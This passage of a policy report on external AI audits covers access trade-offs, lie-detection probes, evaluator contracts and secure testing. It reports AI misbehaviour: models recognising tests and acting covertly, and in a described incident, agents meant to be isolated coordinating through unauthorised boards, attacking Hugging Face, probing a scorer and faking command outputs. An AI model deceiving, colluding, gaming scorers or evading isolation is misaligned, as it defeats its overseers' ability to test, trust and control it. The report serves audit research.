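Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested such trade-offs directly. They varied an auditor's access to a model, the number of queries and the auditor's computing capacity, and measured how well each combination worked. Their framework has seven steps:

1. Choose an audit task and the property to measure.
2. Choose a measure of how well the auditor does.
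3. Design a probe, a small model that takes whatever the auditor can see and estimates the property.
4. Define the resources and a range of values for each.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of resources.
6. Try different probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw level curves, which connect combinations that give the same score.

Each level curve joins combinations of access and query count that give the same score. If a curve runs from little access and many queries to more access and few queries, an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries. If it runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the score. The scores are lower bounds, because a better probe might score higher with the same resources.

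| | Fairness estimation | Manipulation detection | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | Tell whether a reported response really belongs to the query | Tell lies from honest replies |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access | Prediction, then raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, then raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, then log-probabilities, then six hidden layers |
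| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

A hidden layer is an intermediate stage of the model's computation. Goyal and colleagues revealed the layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output, and ran every combination of resources 64 times.

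Mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimates and the true values. If the true gap between two groups is 0.20 and a probe gives estimates of 0.17 and 0.25, the errors are 0.03 and 0.05, so the mean absolute error is 0.04.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates two kinds of case. In lie detection, it is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm, because when lies are rare, most of the replies it flags can be honest. Suppose one reply in a thousand is a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags 2% of honest replies. It would raise about 22 false alarms for every lie it caught.

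**Fairness.** More access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. The small effect of access makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs already has the necessary information.

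To test manipulation, the simulated developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that had the opposite prediction. Auditors who saw only predictions stayed at chance, about 0.50, regardless of how many queries they made or how large their probe was. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. The activations in this experiment were genuine but came from the wrong input. Inventing activations to match the query would be harder to do, but might also be harder to detect.

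The four language models had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probes had no access to these instructions. The table gives AUROC for the largest probe.

| What the auditor sees | Four-model average, 100 transcripts | Four-model average, 3,000 transcripts | Llama, 100 transcripts | Llama, 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.863 | 0.688 | 0.877 |
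| Plus log-probabilities | 0.727 | 0.904 | 0.728 | 0.915 |
| Plus one hidden layer | 0.924 | 0.981 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Plus all six hidden layers | 0.941 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.989 |

With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, an auditor scored 0.90 on average. With access to one hidden layer, the score was 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

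Results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with log-probabilities (0.883) beat 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.849), so more data could make up for the lack of access to internals. An access rule calibrated on Llama would be wrong for Mistral.

These scores are all for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on new kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. On these, average performance with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When Llama and Mistral deliberately chose wrong answers to dangerous multiple-choice questions, the probes did no better than chance. When the probes had access to hidden layers, more data made average performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse. More access also made it worse for some models. The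 probes had probably learned features of one kind of lie, including traces of the instruction to deceive.

### Bargaining over access

Given these results, auditors and developers can negotiate over more than whether access is open or closed. If a developer refuses to reveal a model's internals for a fairness audit, the auditor can ask for more queries instead. In a lie-detection audit, access to one hidden layer may provide most of the benefit of access to six while exposing less. An auditor who suspects that the developer is swapping responses should not accept more queries in place of deeper access, because no number of predictions helped in the experiment. The results support Charnock and colleagues' warning about substitution in some audits but weaken it in others.

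The exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation experiments had five inputs and three small hidden layers, and Goyal and colleagues trained them on artificial data. The language models were much larger, but they gave short replies to statements from a benchmark. Frontier systems may work for hours with tools and could spread a deception over many steps that each look harmless.

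To train their probes, Goyal and colleagues needed complete access and replies that they already knew were lies. They could get both because the models' weights are public. An auditor of a closed model may have neither, and would then have to rely on evidence from open models. In these experiments, "computing capacity" means only the size of the probe. It does not include the cost of running a frontier model for hundreds of hours, which may be the largest expense in a capability test.

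### When a model recognises the test

More queries help little if the model behaves differently whenever it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research calls the ability to tell tests from real use, and to behave accordingly, evaluation awareness. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, gives this as the main reason for deeper access.

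Its most direct evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages reduced the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning while it worked, which ordinary black-box access does not allow.

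A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations and found unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition that the model put into words. Using a later method that turns activations into written explanations, Anthropic found signs of recognition 16% of the time, even though the model had never mentioned a test. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. An outside evaluator who reads only the chain of thought would miss these cases.

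Anthropic has also suppressed the internal representations linked to test recognition in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It asks developers to give them, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools and intermediate activations. It also wants them to get the same kinds of access as internal evaluators, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators do not need it or that an alternative works as well.

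Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it would use the access it is asking for, but the o3 experiment is good evidence that test recognition can change results. Apollo also tells evaluators to assume that recognition is always present and always matters, which the measured rates do not show. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that recognition was not yet distorting the results for Opus 4.6 very much. But a post on the forum LessWrong, *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated a critical analysis*, reports that Apollo could not get meaningful results for Opus 4.6 because the model recognised tests too often.

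Access to activations does not fully solve the problem either. The probes in Goyal and colleagues' experiment had this access and still did badly on unfamiliar lies. Apollo argues that developers would find it harder to train away signs of deception in activations than in outputs. That may be true, but auditors still need to check that a detector works on kinds of deception its designers did not have in mind.

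### Why developers want to give less

Developers worry that evaluators will learn things valuable to competitors. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The parties have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The concern is reasonable, since someone who has studied one company's training methods cannot forget them when advising another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees who move to competitors may be a greater risk, and developers regularly recruit from one another.

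Deeper access also takes staff time to arrange and supervise. Even queries carry risks for the developer, because outsiders can use them to extract training data or train a cheaper imitation of the model. Developers may therefore also resist allowing more queries in place of deeper access.

Some audits do not need access to a model's internals. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Goyal and colleagues' fairness results give some support for testing outputs in fairness audits. Their manipulation results, however, are evidence against relying on output testing for every audit.

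A developer's objection is easier to judge when it concerns a particular item. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that the November agreement lets OpenAI withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and choose which staff Apollo can speak to. thezvi welcomes the project but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Whether the narrower terms matter depends on what OpenAI withholds. Without the training data, for example, Apollo could still assess the claim about strong tests but would have little basis for a conclusion about training.

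### Choosing access for three audit questions

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a chatbot recommends benefits equally often for two groups of applicants. It needs black-box access to the version that officials will use, with the same system prompt, and permission to send enough queries. If m is the margin of error it will accept, the number of test applications per group is about 2 × 0.25 × (1.96/m)². The 0.25 is the worst case, in which the chatbot recommends benefits about half the time, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. A margin of five percentage points requires about 770 applications per group, and halving the margin requires four times as many. Access to the model's internals would add little. If the chatbot is already in use, past decisions are a useful second source because they show how it treated real applicants.

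A smaller state might instead ask whether an unreleased model could break into a replica of its electricity grid's control network. This test needs most of AL1: a version close to the one planned for release, with no safety training, the filters off and the chain of thought visible. The testers also need a large computing budget, details of how the developer got its own best results, and at least 20 business days. They should ask for fine-tuning access if attackers will also be able to fine-tune the model, as they could with a model that anyone can download. Access to activations matters if the score is low enough that the testers suspect sandbagging.

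The hardest case is a regulator asking whether a model would work against its operators when it believes nobody is testing it. The auditor needs to edit the chain of thought, as in the o3 experiment, and to use any tool the developer has for suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested. It should ask for activations from several layers, because a single layer was enough for most of the models in Goyal and colleagues' study but not for Mistral. It also needs monitoring records from the developer's internal use of the model, where the model was doing real work. A detector trained on known lies can help the auditor decide which records to read, but a clean result would not be enough to clear the model. If the developer allows only prompts and outputs, the auditor can describe how the model behaved in the tests but should decline to say how it behaves elsewhere.

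## Agreeing terms between evaluator and developer

An auditor who knows what access a test needs still has to get the developer to agree to it. Developers grant most of this access voluntarily, and they usually choose both the evaluator and the conditions. Those conditions determine how much the evaluator can find out and how much of that the public will learn. Readers seldom see the contract, but they can often work out its main terms from what the evaluator discloses.

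### The AEF-1 minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes minimum operating conditions in a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that helped develop the standard, describes how it meets each of five conditions:

1. Sufficient access and resources. SecureBio asks for a version close to the one planned for release, and another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited for a proper assessment, it says so in its public report.
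2. Few conflicts of interest. It refuses funding that depends on the results, allows no developer to control its research, and discloses who paid, or that nobody did.
3. Analytic autonomy. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the writing. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information.
4. Transparent methods and results. It reports which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, on which versions of the model, and how long it had access.
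5. Protection of sensitive information. It withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property, but developers may not use redactions to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. It also states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

As SecureBio applies it, much of the AEF-1 standard concerns disclosure. An evaluator with poor access can still comply by reporting that its access was poor. Readers can therefore expect an evaluation that followed AEF-1 to describe its limits, but those limits may still be serious.

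### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach shows what outsiders can establish under narrow terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in unusual detail. The three investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, who worked under contract to METR. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on two days on site. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August.

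The evaluator and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

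OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI itself says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either activity.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators could not query it. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. That may be a good reason, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model behaved differently under other conditions. The investigators had to work from records, and because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, they had to ask for each dataset.

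The return visits gave the investigators much better evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simpler rule meant to capture every agent that had used the main message board. To check whether the set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random from a separate copy of the board's contents and tried to find the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

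The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked more than to steal the answers. Many had received impossible tasks by accident, which led them to look for ways to cheat. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded output of their own commands, although every case the investigators found was a small experiment.

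The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered the other 5% of the attacking agents, to read most of the transcripts. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of what the agents were thinking.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

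METR called its answers preliminary. The Decoder reported that METR had acknowledged before the investigation that a full inquiry, including into how training had produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

### From a promise of employee-level access to signed agreements

Apollo Research used the breach to argue for a more permanent arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026). It pointed out that the problem had arisen long before any model was ready for release, so testing the final version could not have caught it, although evaluators working inside the company might have.

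Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedded evaluators earlier that month and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI, and days later the company endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

Private negotiations were more difficult. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was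 to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

METR then published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A day later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems, Reuters reported. Anthropic also described three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier, which so far includes only METR, adds employee-like access.

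On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pact. The table combines the terms announced in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) with OpenAI's statements, quoted by thezvi and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It also includes the Anthropic terms that Reuters reported.

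| Agreement | Work | Access and exclusions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six staff examine risks, incidents and practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto for Anthropic; narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | First tier, with a narrow scope | Anthropic must approve |
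| Anthropic and Faculty (part of Accenture) | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, and whether models behave as intended | Unsettled when Anthropic announced the work in September | Unsettled when Anthropic announced the work in September |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months on whether models subvert their developers' control | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees only | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
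| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope | Model checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's standard practice is to redact confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, from early December, on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, the raw chain of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Transluce controls the text, subject to redactions; no results on internal-only models |
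| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training | "Deep access", which neither party has defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Anthropic's terms for METR come closest to what the two chief executives promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told critics that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

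### Scope, staff and time

Scope comes first in a negotiation because it determines what the evaluator has grounds to ask for later. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments largely as a way to confirm developers' evaluations and safety claims. This is useful, but an evaluator who checks only an agreed list of claims can miss problems outside it. thezvi notes that none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

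Readers can see what an agreement leaves out by comparing it with what the evaluator wanted to examine before negotiations began. METR published its list of questions for incident investigations on 28 July, a day before it reached terms with OpenAI. Unlike that list, the agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote in November that METR's new assessment was also narrower than METR had proposed.

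Access to staff matters because employees know which records exist and where the problems are. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, but Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

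OpenAI has some reason for this rule, since a casual remark can be wrong and the company can be held to a formal statement. But employees are less likely to volunteer bad news when they know the company will hear of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

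Evaluators should report how many employees they interviewed, who chose those employees and whether a manager was present. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. These disclosures will be among the most informative parts of their reports. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) cited Nightingale researchers who thought the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

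The developer may also decide who can work on the evaluator's team. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer has good reason to vet people before letting them into its offices, but it could use the same power to keep out a known critic. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting how many of their proposed staff the developer rejected and why.

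How much time an evaluator needs depends on the task. One employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's summary of the work in October. Six days was much less adequate for reconstructing what 1,200 agents had done. A short engagement also makes evaluators more likely to rely on whatever evidence the developer has ready.

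The dates when data arrived can be more informative than the total length of the engagement. In the Hugging Face case, METR received the fullest set of transcripts only on the last visit and could not repeat some of its earlier experiments on that set. If OpenAI had ended the work after the planned two days, METR would have published conclusions based on transcripts that OpenAI had selected.

### Money and conflicts of interest

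METR takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments but accepts access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. During the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. METR can turn down fees because donors support it. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is not taking payment for its OpenAI pilot either, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. An evaluator that relies on free computing cannot run a large test without the developer's cooperation, even though the computing is not income.

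Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator caused more concern. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with such ties could lose far more than its fee by publishing a damaging report.

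Anthropic acknowledged that standards for funding, access and reporting were unsettled and said it was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, which makes independence and transparency critical. Neither reply addresses the joint business group. Payment by the developer is easier to defend, because companies pay their financial auditors too. But many countries restrict the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and the open letter calls for a similar separation.

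Goodfire's position is also ambiguous. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do valuable research under these terms, but that research should not count as an audit.

Tech Policy Press describes a proposal for frontier companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. Supporters argue that philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to support enough evaluators. With pooled money, no evaluator would depend on fees from the company it was assessing. But the industry would still be paying, so the evaluators' independence would depend heavily on who chose them.

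A funding statement in an evaluation report may cover only that evaluation. To find other commercial ties, a reader has to look at partnership announcements, investor lists and reports of acquisition talks.

### From confidentiality to publication

Evaluators normally sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see anything. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Reuters saw another contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but if test results count as confidential, the developer can block publication of the findings. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

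Developers usually get a chance to correct mistakes in a report before publication. Evaluators should want this, since they work with unfamiliar systems and can misread a log. Problems arise when developers also comment on emphasis. METR edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of its Hugging Face report in response to feedback from OpenAI. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. Readers cannot see how such edits changed a report unless the evaluator publishes both versions. An evaluator that does not publish both can at least separate factual corrections from other changes and let the developer publish its disagreements under its own name.

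Redaction clauses vary in the grounds they allow and in what the evaluator can disclose about the redactions. Anthropic can require METR to make only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects the conclusion. Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers will see the material withheld from the public.

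METR regularly publishes a summary statement on redactions. One appears at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The wording is almost the same as in the Hugging Face report, so a future report with weaker wording, or with no statement, would deserve attention. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers also tried to mark every conclusion that depended on non-public evidence. Readers still have to trust METR that a redaction did not matter, but they know which conclusions require that trust.

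A developer with the right to approve publication can stop a report altogether, while one that can only redact must let it appear with visible gaps. Anthropic has the right to approve publication of SecureBio's current review, although SecureBio's own principles give SecureBio control over its reports and let developers identify only confidential information. SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, and Anthropic has said that it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. If the new review appears, it should explain how Anthropic used its power of approval.

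The restriction on internal-only models may be the most serious in the November agreements. Transluce will examine at least one such model but can publish results only about models that OpenAI has released. Outsiders can test released models to some extent, but they have no other way to learn about internal ones. Apollo's main argument for embedding was that serious risks can arise before release. OpenAI's board committee will get the findings on internal models, but other governments and the public will not.

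*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators maximise transparency by default and publish enough for others to judge the quality of an evaluation and, where feasible, replicate it. Under that approach, a developer would need a reason for each item it wanted to keep unpublished.

When a report is never published, readers have no redaction marks to show them that something was withheld. They can record each evaluation and its expected end date when the parties announce it, then ask what happened if no report appears. Transluce's six-week evaluation, for example, should end in January 2027.

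### Protection from retaliation

A developer can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's work depends on good relationships with developers. In its Hugging Face report, it acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders investigate future incidents. It said this concern had influenced decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

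METR's reasoning is understandable, because a single severe report could deprive the public of many later ones. But it also means a developer can influence a report without making a threat. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the evaluators' open letter calling for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings.

Employees who help evaluators may need protection too. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. The stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi does not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage others from talking to evaluators. All three researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.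 One recalled that, just before he left, he saw outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access.

Contracts can reduce this pressure by setting the length of the engagement in advance, limiting the reasons for ending it early, and letting the evaluator announce that it has ended. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This lets it bypass the managers whose work it is assessing, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

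Retaliation is hard to detect from outside. An evaluator that publishes a critical report and is then missing from the developer's next system card may have lost its access or been busy with other work. The evaluator can resolve this by disclosing whether it asked to take part. METR's list of past evaluations also helps a little, because it distinguishes work done in partnership with a company from work done without the company's involvement.

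### Researchers without a contract

Most researchers will never negotiate these terms. They test released products through ordinary accounts, and the terms of service may forbid the testing they need to do. To repeat GAO's tests of whether chatbots would help plan an attack, for example, a researcher has to try to get past the safeguards. The developer might treat this as misuse and close the account or even sue.

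A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who do independent research in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a study of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for such research. Some rewarded people who found security flaws, but few protected research on other kinds of harm. In July 2023, many leading companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for safe harbours.

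The proposal is modeled on cybersecurity practice, where many companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who look for flaws and report them responsibly. US Department of Justice safeguards and established norms for disclosing vulnerabilities support those promises. An AI developer would need to promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules or suspend their accounts for the testing itself. The promise about accounts matters because a researcher who loses an account cannot finish the work, even if nobody sues.

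Developers cannot easily tell researchers from attackers, because a request for help with a weapon looks the same from either. They could ask researchers to register in advance, but they would then be choosing their own critics. An independent body such as a university could vet researchers instead, or the developer could review suspensions and restore the accounts of people who had followed the rules. Those rules can require researchers to leave other users' data alone, avoid real targets and report dangerous findings privately before publishing.

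A company's promise binds only that company. It cannot stop legal action by a prosecutor, or by another business whose systems the researcher enters without permission. Researchers in other countries may also face different computer-misuse laws. Legislation could give broader protection within one country.

For researchers in smaller states, a safe harbour may be the easiest of these protections to obtain, since it requires no visit to the developer's offices and no access to trade secrets. It would let them test how well a released model's safeguards work in their own languages and against local threats. They would still need a separate agreement to test an unreleased model, turn off its safeguards or read the developer's records.

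## Protecting secrets during outside testing

A contract can forbid an evaluator from publishing a developer's secrets, but it cannot stop a thief from taking them off the evaluator's computers. It also does not let the evaluator check whether the developer has kept a promise not to record the test questions. Both sides therefore need protection while the test is running.

### Secrets on both sides

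A developer's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Developers also want to protect the architecture, training methods and safeguards. Customer data needs protection too, because a company may have trained a model on material from users of its other services, and privacy law can limit who may see that material.

Evaluators mainly need to keep unpublished test questions out of developers' training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also contain classified or hazardous information.

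Test methods can be worth hiding because a developer that knows exactly what a test measures can raise the score without improving the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars recognised an official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

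Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict using sets. P_D is the information the developer wants to keep private, and R_E is the information the evaluator needs from the developer. Likewise, P_E is the information the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_D is the information the developer needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if P_D overlaps with R_E or P_E overlaps with R_D. If both pairs overlap, the problem is mutual.

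Evaluators may need information that the developer wants to hide, such as a model's activations. The developer has no real need to see the test questions, but it does want to check that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits. The obvious way to check is to monitor everything the evaluator does, which would reveal the questions.

Testing through a developer's ordinary interface resolves this conflict in the developer's favour, because the questions arrive on its servers and the evaluator must trust the developer not to keep a copy. Some companies offer certain customers a service without data retention, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators can get this service or verify that no data is kept. The creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

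There are two main objections to hiding tests from developers. Secrecy can protect a bad test from criticism, and developers often know best how to test their own models. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, and that developers can share more about a model without seeing the questions. These replies answer the second objection better than the first, because accreditation shows that an evaluator is generally competent but is little evidence of the quality of any particular test.

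### What RUSI found about secure access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, studied the problem mostly from the developer's side. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on individual consultations. The 39 experts consulted included developers, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. Google supported the project. The study covers closed models and private or independent evaluators, so its risk ratings may not fit a government testing institute.

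Hurel and colleagues found that developers decide on access case by case, with inconsistent security requirements and no shared international standard. As a result, developers restrict access out of caution, and evaluators cannot get what they need. The terms for access also vary. For example, the study uses Charnock and colleagues' three access levels but places the raw chain of thought at the second level, whereas they include it in the first.

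The study's main product is a matrix that rates each type of access against risks such as model theft, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because an intruder could alter the model's behaviour for all later users. Every type of access carries some risk, even access to prompts and outputs. Stolen credentials, and accounts left open after an evaluation ends, make all the other risks worse.

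These ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Most of their real-world examples did not involve evaluators. In the closest example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The study shows that evaluators could leak secrets, but gives little evidence of how often they do.

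It recommends action in three areas:

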